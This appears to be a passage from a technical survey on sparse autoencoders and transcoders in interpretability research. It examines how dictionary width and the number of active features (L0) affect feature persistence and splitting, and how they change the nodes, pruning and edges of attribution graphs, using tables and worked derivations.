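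Peng and colleagues tested the principle on sparse autoencoders for two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, so the features describe texts rather than tokens. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. The dictionaries use the TopK rule, and $k$, the number of active features, is 32 for the four narrowest, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two widest.

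A feature counts as persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a feature in every wider dictionary at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of Gemini features and 69.4% of Nemotron features were persistent when matched by decoder direction. When matched by activation correlation instead, 59.7% and 66.4% were persistent. This is strong evidence that many features survive a 32-fold increase in width, at least in embedding models.

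Common features persisted more often, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, Peng and colleagues used firing frequency alone to predict which features would persist, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wider dictionaries also had about as many broad features as narrower ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, the clusters found by k-means, a standard clustering method, just got smaller as their number grew. The longer tail is weaker evidence than the matching because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the fixed number of active features partly forces it.

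Some of the features that do not persist combine several meanings. One in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. The widest dictionary has separate features for these meanings. Losing such a feature is an improvement, but would still change any analysis that relied on it.

In a smaller study, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a six-layer transformer that writes molecules as strings of text. They also found overlap between widths. The average best-match similarity between dictionaries of 2,048 and 8,192 features was above 0.92 in the early layers, and recovery was weaker in deeper ones. This average is an easier test than persistence because it hides features that have no close match.

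### Parent features that vanish and return

Under the recovery principle, a parent feature that disappears when its children get their own features should come back once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues saw this happen in the Gemini dictionaries with the feature for words that start with "a".

- With 512 features, one feature fires on 88% to 100% of the test words in each of four groups, those starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as".
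- With 2,048 features, the best "a" feature still fires on every "ah" word but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, which now have features of their own.
- With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature fires on at least 93% of each group, and all four groups also have their own features.

The parent can return because a TopK dictionary saves nothing by using fewer than $k$ features. Once $k$ is large enough for the parent and the child to fire together, merging them has no advantage. In the previous section's worked example, a dictionary with room for three features did better without a parent because the example penalized every active feature.

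But $k$ increased with width in this experiment, so either change could have brought the parent feature back. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features with $k=128$, the value used for the widest dictionaries, and the dip disappeared. The parent had been missing mainly because the narrower dictionaries allowed too few active features.

Allowing more active features did not make the dictionaries match better overall. In each comparison, only the narrower dictionary changed. The table shows the share of persistent directions before and after the change.

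| Width | Original $k$ | Gemini, original $k$ | Gemini, $k=128$ | Nemotron, original $k$ | Nemotron, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases. At the two smaller widths, some of the wider dictionaries had $k=64$ or less, and this mismatch in $k$ could explain part of the fall. It can't explain the results at 32,768 features, because the only two wider dictionaries also have $k=128$. At that width, persistence fell for Gemini and rose slightly for Nemotron, so equal L0 does not guarantee a better match. Sparse autoencoders also differ between random seeds, a problem that *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve. A second Gemini dictionary of 32,768 features shared only 54.5% of its directions with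 the first, slightly more than the 48.5% that persisted across widths.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

For transcoders, the main evidence is Shabalin and Piotrowski's sweep at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which compares the features with the layer's 10,240 MLP neurons. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively and responds to different inputs in each case, so they treat its two sides as separate units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same side of one neuron.

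The table covers their TopK transcoders with 64 active features per token. The matched-neurons column compares only decoders, so its test is looser than the one in the neuron-features column.

| Width | Alive features | Neurons matched by at least one feature | Neuron features | Neuron features' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 32K | 78.3% | 8.1K | 25.0% |
| 65K | 65K | 86.7% | 10.2K | 20.2% |
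| 131K | 130K | 89.9% | 11.8K | 16.3% |
| 262K | 259K | 93.3% | 14.2K | 19.6% |
| 1M | 895K | 93.0% | 11.5K | 12.8% |

With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, the share of neurons that match a feature levels off at about 93% as the dictionary widens. With a stricter cutoff of 0.9, the share rises from 56% to 86% and then dips to 85%, so at least 40% of the neurons must have a match in both the narrowest and the widest dictionary. Two features that each have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the same side of a neuron have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. With the 0.7 cutoff, two features could match the same neuron and still be perpendicular to each other.

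This is the best evidence so far of a core of transcoder features that does not depend on width. But the core's share of active features generally falls as width grows. Of the 64 features active on a token, about 16 are neuron features at the smallest width and about 8 at the largest, though the share rises again at 262K.

The neuron features may matter more than their number suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each one's output responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. These stable features therefore appear to account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's local behaviour, although that agreement is low.

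They also counted neuron features in attribution graphs, with a cutoff of 0.6. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, compared with at most 33% in the first third. Each set of graphs came from a transcoder of a single width, so the counts cannot show whether the same nodes appear at another width, but they suggest that late layers should be easier to match across widths.

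Neuron features seldom split. In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with 262K features, a matched neuron typically has two neuron features, one for each side, and the average is 2.5. One exception is a neuron in layer 21 that responds to a range of character positions within a line of text. Two features for the same side of this neuron prefer slightly different positions in that range.

### Whether the number of features levels off

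If a model had a fixed number of features, the number a dictionary finds should stop rising at some width. Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts of alive features seem to level off in this way in only one of their two training codebases. In that codebase, a JumpReLU transcoder with an L0 of about 30 had 202K alive features at a width of 262K, 263K at 524K and 262K at 1M, while TopK transcoders had 83K, 100K and 111K. In the other codebase, which produced the table above, a TopK transcoder with a million features and the same $k$ had 895K alive, eight times the 111K in the first codebase.

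The difference must come from the training recipe, because the layer, the width and $k$ are the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect the cause is the starting size of the encoder weights, which shrinks as width grows in the codebase that produced few alive features. They also counted alive features on only about 200,000 tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would usually look dead.

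A high count also doesn't show that refinement continues indefinitely. In a TopK transcoder with 262K features, the encoders of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values after training. Training had only partly moved many of them away from those values, so part of what they respond to may be left over from initialisation. The number of features that reappeared in a second training run rose only from 9,800 at a width of 32K to 22,000 at 1M, though a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 such features at 262K.

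These counts also help explain why neuron features' share of activations falls in the table. In the codebase where the number of alive features barely grows, that share stays nearly constant, at about 47% for the JumpReLU transcoders from 262K to 1M. So the nominal width matters less than the number of alive features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether the number of meaningful features levels off as the dictionary widens, using a network whose task limits that number. They compare the question to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a greater length. They trained a small network with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks (deciding whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones) and fitted sparse autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 features.

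Their measure is not a plain count. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all activation, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 100 when a hundred features are equally active, and lower when a few of them account for most of the activity. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes, and Bereska and colleagues attribute this growth to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

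$F$ does level off, but this is weak evidence about rare features. If a feature with share $p$ of all activation splits into two equally active halves, $F$ grows by a factor of $2^p$, an increase of 7% for a feature with a tenth of all activation and 0.007% for one with a ten-thousandth. $F$ can therefore look flat while hundreds of rare features keep splitting, and each split would change the graph of any prompt on which those features fire.

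### How much L0 explains

Leask et al. and Peng et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a dictionary recovers atoms in order of frequency as it grows, a wider one will always have features that a narrower one lacks, so the 657 novel features in GPT-2 are not evidence against a stable core. They do disagree about features that don't keep their old form in a wider dictionary, such as combinations like "blue square". Peng et al. attribute these to an L0 that is too low. The GPT-2 dictionaries could well have this problem, since their L0 was never above 44, though the right value for GPT-2 is unknown.

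The vanishing "a" feature is good evidence for this explanation, and the transcoder sweep is consistent with it. With 128 active features per token, the number of neuron features rose with width and then stayed level. With fewer, it began to fall at the largest widths, as it does in the table above. Shabalin and Piotrowski think that stronger competition to be active makes features specialise and align less with the neurons. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, when $k$ was far too small, the persistence of activations fell more than that of decoder directions. Two dictionaries can thus contain matching directions that fire on different inputs, which matters for circuit tracing because a graph only includes features that fire.

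L0 can also be too high. In the parity network, the dictionaries that kept growing were those with the weakest sparsity penalty, which lets many features fire at once and split the computation among them. Allowing as many active features as possible is therefore not enough to avoid splitting.

Even with the right L0, an autoencoder may not recover the true components. Choi and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 768 dimensions from a known list of components, all equally common, with about 60 present in each sample. They gave TopK autoencoders exactly 60 active features. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 components, 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.18 with 12,288. Recovery was even worse when some components were more common than others.

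The method that Choi and colleagues propose drops the encoder and searches for the best activations separately for each sample. It recovered the components almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the standard autoencoders failed to meet the recovery principle's requirement that training come close to the lowest possible error. The simulations of Choi and colleagues are harder than those of Peng and colleagues, which had only 8 atoms active in 512 dimensions, and nobody knows which are closer to a real MLP. But transcoders for circuit tracing use the same kind of single-pass encoder as the standard autoencoders. An analyst can raise L0 to keep a broad parent feature in the dictionary, but this may do little to make the rarer features match.

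## How width changes the number of nodes

Before pruning, the size of an attribution graph depends on L0 and only indirectly on width. Every feature active at a token position becomes a node, so the number of feature nodes is roughly the number of prompt tokens times L0. The widest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an L0 of 88, which gives about 880 feature nodes for a ten-token prompt. A CLT with 300,000 features and the same L0 would also give about 880, although it has only 3% as many features.

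The number of other nodes doesn't depend on width. There is one input node per token, a few output nodes, and one error node for each layer and token position. The first layer of Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has no MLP, so they reconstruct 17 layers, and a ten-token prompt adds 170 error nodes.

PLT graphs are much larger than CLT graphs. With a per-layer L0 of 100 in a 26-layer model, ten tokens give 26,000 feature nodes, about 30 times as many as with the 18-layer model's CLT. Part of the difference comes from repetition, as in the chain of Copenhagen features from the first section. Draye and colleagues point out that similar features often appear in several layers.

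### L0 and reconstruction error by width

A wider dictionary therefore gives a larger unpruned graph only if its L0 is higher. At a constant sparsity penalty, L0 rose with width in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not in the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore raised the penalty only for Haiku, and its L0 then fell. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this range gave readable graphs.

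Both outcomes are possible because a wider dictionary can add active features or remove them. A new feature for a component that the narrower dictionary had no room for adds one active feature wherever that component occurs. Splitting a feature into children that never fire together adds none, and absorption removes one. Leask and colleagues saw both effects in their stitching experiments. In the 18-layer model, additions and removals seem to have cancelled out. In Haiku, additions outnumbered removals, perhaps because a more capable model has more components left to cover.

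A TopK transcoder fixes the number of active features, so researchers can vary its width without changing that number. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base this way, with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and always 360 active features per token.

| Dictionaries | Total width | L0 as width grows | L0 at the largest width | Error at the largest width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 300K to 10M | about constant | 88 | 11.5% |
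| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300K to 30M | falls | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 295K to 1.18M | fixed | 360 | 27.1% |

The error is the share of the MLP outputs that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, averaged over layers. It fell as width increased in all three cases. The error values are hard to compare between rows because the models, training data and exact error measures differ.

In the Qwen3 sweep, the error was proportional to width to the power −0.16, so each doubling of the width lowered it by about 11%. Doubling the number of active features (L0) lowered the error by about 9%. It also doubles the number of feature nodes in the graph, while doubling the width leaves that number unchanged. If the power law held far beyond the fourfold range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as wide.

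Zhuo and colleagues object that L0 shifts along with width in Ameisen and colleagues' work, so the two effects can't be separated. This criticism is fair for the Haiku dictionaries but weaker for the 18-layer model, where L0 hardly changed. In practice, JumpReLU training can also miss its L0 target. Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with a target of 360 active features per token, and it ended up at 452. On a ten-token prompt, that means about 4,500 feature nodes instead of 3,600, with no change in width.

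### What can happen to a parent's node

Even if the total stays at 880, the nodes themselves can change. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a broad feature that is active on some prompt, and an analyst traces the same prompt with a wider dictionary. Four things can happen to the parent's node or to the error node next to it:

- One child fires in the parent's place. For example, a feature for the capitalised word "Digital" replaces one for the word in any spelling. The number of nodes stays the same.
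- Several children fire together, one for the word's meaning and another for its capital letter, say. The number of nodes goes up.
- The parent still exists in the wider dictionary, but a child has absorbed its work on this input and fires instead. The number of nodes stays the same, or falls by one if the narrow dictionary needed a second feature to represent the child's own part. If the absorption is only partial, the parent still fires weakly and keeps its node.
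- A new feature takes over part of what the narrow dictionary left to the error node. The number of feature nodes rises by one, and the error node remains with weaker edges.

A single pair of graphs isn't enough to distinguish the first case from absorption, because the parent is missing from the wide graph either way. The analyst would have to check whether the wider dictionary has a feature similar to the parent that fires on other prompts.

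When L0 is the same at both widths, the increases and decreases must balance on average, and in a TopK dictionary they balance exactly. If a parent splits into three children that all fire on a token, two other features, those with the weakest output, no longer fire there, and their contribution returns to the error nodes.

It isn't clear how common each case is. Training most strongly favors splitting a feature into children that never occur together, which leaves the number of nodes unchanged. But features with overlapping roles do fire together in real graphs. In the acronym graph from the first section, three features respond to "Digital" and six promote words that start with D. It isn't known whether a narrower CLT would have fewer of these features.

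### How a split adds nodes after pruning

Analysts mostly work with pruned graphs, where a split can change the node count even if L0 is constant. Suppose the output of a small graph has three incoming edges: 6.0 from a feature P (0.60 of the total), 2.5 from a feature Q (0.25) and 1.5 from an error node R (0.15). This example ranks only these three nodes and ignores everything upstream. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues keeps the nodes whose cumulative share is at most 0.8, so it keeps only P.

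Suppose P splits into three children that fire together, with edges of 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2 to the output. These edges add up to 6.0, so the output receives the same total as before.

| Rank | Before the split | Share | Cumulative share | After the split | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.60 | 0.60 | C1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Q | 0.25 | 0.85 | Q | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | R | 0.15 | 1.00 | C2 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
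| 4 | | | | R | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 5 | | | | C3 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

C1, Q and C2 survive, so the pruned graph has three nodes instead of one. Q is now in the graph even though its edge and share are the same as before. It enters because a node's cumulative share includes everything ranked above it, which was all of P before the split and is now only C1. An analyst who compared the two pruned graphs might wrongly conclude that only the wider dictionary shows the model using Q. The pruned graph has also lost C3, which made up a fifth of P's contribution.

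The result depends on the exact pruning rule. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) keeps the smallest set of top nodes that reaches 80%, including the node that crosses the threshold. Under this rule, P and Q remain before the split, and C1, Q, C2 and the error node R remain after it. The count again rises by two, but this time one of the added nodes is an error node.

An uneven split may not add a node after pruning. If the children's edges are 5.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pseudocode's rule keeps only the strongest child. A new feature that takes 1.0 of the error node's 1.5 adds a node before pruning but not after, because P and Q still rank above it. The example assumes that all the children push the output in the same direction. Children with opposite signs would raise the total of absolute edge weights, as the next section explains.

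If all 880 feature nodes of a ten-token prompt had equal influence, pruning would have to keep about 700 of them to reach 80% of the total influence. The default settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes, so influence is concentrated in a few. If a wider dictionary spread the same influence more evenly, the pruned graph could grow several times larger while the unpruned graph stayed the same size.

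### Influence that moves from error nodes to features

A lower reconstruction error should also shift influence from error nodes to features. Ameisen and colleagues measured this with the replacement and completeness scores of unpruned graphs, averaged over 260 prompts. Both scores rose with the number of features, with large but diminishing returns. Switching from PLTs to CLTs made more difference than width did. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the CLT with 10 million features had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the PLTs with the same total width. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

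Error nodes also count towards the 80%, so a higher replacement score tends to change which kinds of nodes survive pruning. In a narrow dictionary's pruned graph, a larger share of the nodes are error nodes, which an analyst can't interpret. A wider dictionary can therefore give a graph of the same size that explains more.

More active features also raise the replacement score, so comparisons between widths are fair only at equal L0. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT of the same width on the same 100 prompts.

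| Type of CLT | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK over a whole batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU dictionary had the worst reconstruction but still came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that, in the extreme case, a graph with every MLP neuron as a node has no error and a replacement score of 1, so they compare neurons and transcoders only at matched L0.

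This problem should be small for the 18-layer model, where L0 was about the same at every width. But Ameisen and colleagues trained the larger dictionaries for more steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

### The pruning threshold

Changing the pruning threshold can change the number of nodes as much as a large change in width plausibly could. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds, using the same transcoder each time.

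| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the number of nodes by 2.5. For splitting to have the same effect, every node in the default graph would have to be replaced by two or three children that fire together and all survive pruning. This result comes from a single prompt, but the differences are so large that a node count means little unless the threshold is known.

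The graph has a long tail of weak nodes. The top 27 nodes hold about 2.6% of the influence each, the next 28 hold roughly 0.4% each, and the 82 between the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 hold about 0.1% each. Many nodes near the cutoff have almost equal influence, so small changes in influence can decide which of them enter the graph.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity for autoencoders that differ only in their training seed. The test expresses each feature of one autoencoder as a combination of a few features of the other, and measures how much of a graph's squared norm this translation recovers. It recovers 0.85 when it can use all of the other autoencoder's features and 0.47 when it can use only those selected for the other graph. Most of the loss comes from features close to the cutoff, since putting back the nearest tenth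 recovers 73% of it.

These figures come from autoencoder graphs of equal width, so they may not carry over to transcoders. But dictionaries of different widths also come from different training runs, so some of the nodes that change between widths would probably have changed after retraining at the same width. Without a second run at the same width, there is no way to tell how many.

Training a sparser transcoder and pruning more heavily are also partly interchangeable ways to get a small graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues took CLTs for GPT-2 with different L0 values and pruned their graphs to different degrees. For a given final size, the graphs explained most when L0 was about five to ten times the number of active features per token that remained after pruning. Very sparse transcoders with no pruning and dense ones with heavy pruning both did worse. By this rule, which does not cover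 width, an analyst who wants ten nodes per token should train for an L0 of 50 to 100 and prune down to ten. The widest CLT for the 18-layer model has an L0 of 88, which would be in that range.

### Node caps

In many published graphs, the number of features is also limited before pruning. Computing the edges into a feature takes a backward pass through the model, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features, and the matrix of edges grows with the square of that number. The 26,000 feature nodes in the PLT example above would need a matrix with 676 million entries. In their *circuit-tracer* paper, Hanna and colleagues warn that the matrix becomes prohibitively large on long prompts, and the library lets users limit the number of features.

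Hanna and colleagues' package includes at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, and Hanna and Ameisen use the same limit. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a language model is correct, caps feature nodes at 8,192 and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. Shabalin and Piotrowski allow up to 100,000.

A cap of 7,500 nodes doesn't affect short prompts with a sparse CLT. A prompt would reach the cap at about 85 tokens with an L0 of 88, and at about 21 tokens with an L0 of 360. In the PLT example, three tokens are enough to reach it.

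The cap needs an estimate of which features matter before all the edges are known. Ameisen and colleagues describe a way to do this for long prompts:

1. Start from the output nodes and compute the edges into them.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating the features whose own inputs are still unknown as error nodes.
3. Compute the edges into the most influential of those features, and update the estimates.
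4. Repeat until the graph has the chosen number of explored nodes.

When two widths both reach the cap, their graphs have the same number of feature nodes before pruning, whatever the dictionaries' L0. Splitting then reduces the share of influence that the graph captures. In the toy graph, a cap of two feature nodes would keep P and Q before the split, with 85% of the influence, and C1 and Q after it, with 53%. Under an influence threshold, the same split produces a larger graph instead. An analyst who doesn't know that the cap was reached could easily mistake the missing influence for a flaw in the wider dictionary.

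### Counting the nodes at several widths

Nobody seems to have published node counts for one prompt at several widths. Ameisen and colleagues report how the scores change with width, but the node counts above come from a single dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues computed attribution graphs at only one of their widths. Hanna and Ameisen traced five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but all the transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, so any difference in graph size comes from the language model, not the width.

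This comparison can be made with public dictionaries. Besides the PLTs of Gemma Scope 2, Hanna and colleagues' package documentation lists two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. A useful experiment would trace the same few hundred prompts with both CLTs, with a cap high enough that no prompt reaches it, and count the feature nodes before pruning and at several pruning thresholds. It should also report each dictionary's L0 on those prompts, since a difference in L0 would itself change the counts. To separate the effect of width from that of retraining, the experiment would also need a second CLT of one of the two widths, trained with a different seed.

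## How width changes edges and paths

A wider dictionary can change a graph's edges even when the number of nodes stays the same. Nobody seems to have published the edges of one prompt's graph at several widths, but the edge formula determines much of how feature splitting changes the edges.

### Outgoing edges (a derivation)

Suppose a parent feature $P$ splits into children $C_1, \dots, C_n$ in the same layer. Let $a$ stand for a feature's activation and $d^\ell$ for the decoder vector it writes to layer $\ell$. Suppose also that on this prompt the children together write what the parent wrote, at every layer:

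$$\sum_k a_k\, d_k^{\ell} = a_P\, d_P^{\ell}.$$

An edge depends linearly on activation times decoder, so for any target $t$ that exists at both widths

$$\sum_k A_{C_k \to t} = \sum_{\ell} \Big(\sum_k a_k\, d_k^{\ell}\Big)^{T} J_\ell\, W_{enc,t} = A_{P \to t}.$$

The children's edges add up exactly to the parent's. $J_\ell$ is the same at both widths because it depends only on the original model's run on the prompt.

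A PLT has to meet the condition at a single layer, while a CLT has to meet it at every layer the parent writes to. If the children write too little to layer 5 and make up the difference in layer 6, a target in layer 6 receives a smaller total than before, because it reads the residual stream before the layer 6 MLP writes to it. A target in layer 7 receives the same total as before along the residual stream.

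The condition rarely holds exactly, because splitting lowers the loss by letting the children write something different from the parent. In the worked example from the section on splitting, the broad parent feature writes $p+\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$ and the child writes $p+q_1$. A target that reads only the $p$ direction gets an edge of 1 from either. A target that reads the $q_1$ direction with an encoder of length 1 gets 0.25 from the parent and 0.5 from the child, and one that reads $q_2$ gets 0.25 from the parent and nothing from the child. The error node in the narrow graph makes up the difference, with an edge of +0.25 to the $q_1$ target and −0.25 to the $q_2$ target.

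At any width, a layer's feature contributions, its error node and any decoder bias add up to the layer's true MLP output $y^\ell$. The edges that carry this output to a target therefore add up to $(y^\ell)^T J_\ell W_{enc,t}$, which depends on the dictionary only through the target's encoder. An output token has no learned encoder, so it receives the same total from each layer at every width, and changing the width only redistributes that total among features and error nodes.

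*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* proves a more general version. If dictionary A's decoders are combinations of dictionary B's ($D_A = D_B M$), and the same holds for the encoders ($E_A = N E_B$), then the matrices of edge weights satisfy

$$W_A = N\, W_B\, M$$

for any two widths. Between autoencoders that differ only in training seed, combinations of a few features reproduced 57% of the squared norm of the full weight matrix, while pairing each feature with at most one counterpart reproduced 22%. Even without a change of width, one-to-one matching misses most of the edge structure.

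### Incoming edges (a derivation)

A child of a target feature $T$ has to fire in some of the parent's contexts and stay silent in others, so its encoder needs something that the parent's lacks. Write the encoder of child $j$ as the parent's plus a context-specific part $r_j$. The edge from a source $s$ is then

$$A_{s \to T_j} = A_{s \to T} + a_s \sum_{\ell} (d_s^{\ell})^{T} J_\ell\, r_j.$$

When a source feature splits, the children's edges add up to the parent's edge. When a target feature splits, each child gets the parent's full edge plus an extra term. This term is zero for sources that write nothing along $r_j$, and it gives the child new edges from features that describe the context.

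Suppose a broad "say during" feature gets an input of 5 from features indicating that a preposition comes next. One of its children fires only before the names of wars. This child gets the same 5, plus 3 from a "war" feature that had no edge to the parent, and it has a higher threshold. The "war" feature accounts for 37.5% of the child's input. An analyst could conclude that the topic of war is a reason the model predicts "during", when it may only explain why this child fires and its sibling doesn't.

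Some of the new edges may be meaningless, because part of $r_j$ could be left over from the encoder's random initialization.

Absorption can add negative edges because it subtracts a multiple of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, so whatever excites the child inhibits the parent. If the parent becomes inactive, it has no node and the graph doesn't show the inhibition. With partial absorption, the parent stays weakly active and keeps its node. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's activation of 0.22 corresponds to inputs of roughly +1 from its own component and −0.78 from the child's. In a graph, such a node could make it look as if the word "short" suppressed the "starts with S" feature, even if the language model contains no such inhibition.

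### From one edge to twelve

If $P$ splits into three children and $T$ into four, and all seven fire on the prompt, the single edge from $P$ to $T$ becomes 3 × 4 = 12 edges. Suppose the original edge was 6 and the children of $P$ contribute 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. If the children of $T$ keep the parent's encoder, each receives all three contributions, which sum to 6, so the twelve edges add up to 24.

Normalisation divides the edges into each target by their total, so influence doesn't quadruple. As long as all the signs agree, the children of $P$ together have the same influence through the children of $T$ as $P$ had through $T$. But the second pruning step scores edges one at a time. The original edge's score is spread over twelve edges, so some can fall below the cutoff even though the connection between the two groups is as strong as before.

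If only one child fires on each side, there is still one edge, but real graphs contain many parallel edges. In the acronym graph, three "Digital" features excite the six "say D_" features, so one arrow in the simplified diagram can stand for up to 18 edges. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Parallel edges also affect how a circuit is interpreted. Lindsey and colleagues describe models that seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated "-ent" features. They leave open whether the language model combines several imperfect rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

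One proposal is to limit the number of edges during training. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes CLTs in which each feature depends on only a few upstream features. The connections often looked interpretable, but allowing fewer of them increased reconstruction error. The work is at an early stage.

### Children with opposite signs (a derivation)

In the toy graph from the previous section, suppose $P$ instead splits into two children whose edges to the output are +8 and −2. This could happen if the context-specific part of the second child's decoder contributes negatively to the output.

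| Source | Edge before the split | Share | Edge after the split | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +6.0 | 0.60 | | |
| C1 | | | +8.0 | 0.57 |
| C2 | | | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Q | +2.5 | 0.25 | +2.5 | 0.18 |
| R (error) | +1.5 | 0.15 | +1.5 | 0.11 |

The children's edges still sum to 6 and the output still receives 10 in total. But the absolute values of the output's incoming edges now sum to 14, so the group's share rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and the share of $Q$ falls from 0.25 to 0.18, although $Q$ itself has not changed. If the children's edges are $6+c$ and $-c$, the group's share is $(6+2c)/(10+2c)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows.

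The distortion also changes the influence of every node upstream. Suppose node X supplies half the input of $Q$, and node Y supplies a fifth of the input of $P$ and of each of $P$'s children. Before the split, X has an influence of 0.125 through $Q$ and Y has 0.12 through $P$. After the split, X has 0.09 and Y has 0.14, so Y now ranks above X.

The split also reduces the error node's share of the output from 0.15 to 0.11, which raises the replacement score if the children's own inputs are as well explained as the parent's were. A higher score at a larger width could therefore partly reflect cancellation between features instead of better reconstruction. The pseudocode's pruning rule keeps C1 and $Q$ but drops C2, so the pruned graph contains a contribution of +8 from a group whose real contribution is +6.

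Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before normalising. The group's share is then 0.67 and $Q$'s is 0.21, so the distortion is smaller but doesn't disappear. Summing a group's signed edges before normalising would remove it, but this requires knowing which nodes belong together.

It isn't known how often sibling features have edges with opposite signs in real graphs. In the acronym graph, all three "Digital" features have positive edges to the same downstream nodes.

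### Steps that a narrow dictionary leaves out

A path can only pass through features in the dictionary. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", "Texas" features excite "say Austin" features, and shortcut paths also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas", 30% directly from "Dallas" and 20% from error nodes, and that "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas". The graph then traces 80% of the input back to "Dallas". If a narrow dictionary has no "Texas" feature, the MLP outputs that represented Texas become part of the error nodes, which now supply 70% of the input to "say Austin". The only path left from "Dallas" is the direct edge, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

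A missing intermediate feature can also shorten the average path length, which weights paths by influence and counts only those that start at input tokens. From "Dallas" to "say Austin", the average is 1.6 steps with the "Texas" feature and 1 without it. A short average path can therefore mean the dictionary lacks features for some intermediate steps.

Arithmetic gives a case in which a step has to exist. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from its inputs, so for two-number additions

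$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4).$$

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4. A single feature therefore can't compute "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph has an intermediate feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. If a narrower dictionary had the sum feature but not the intermediate one, the missing input would have to come from error nodes.

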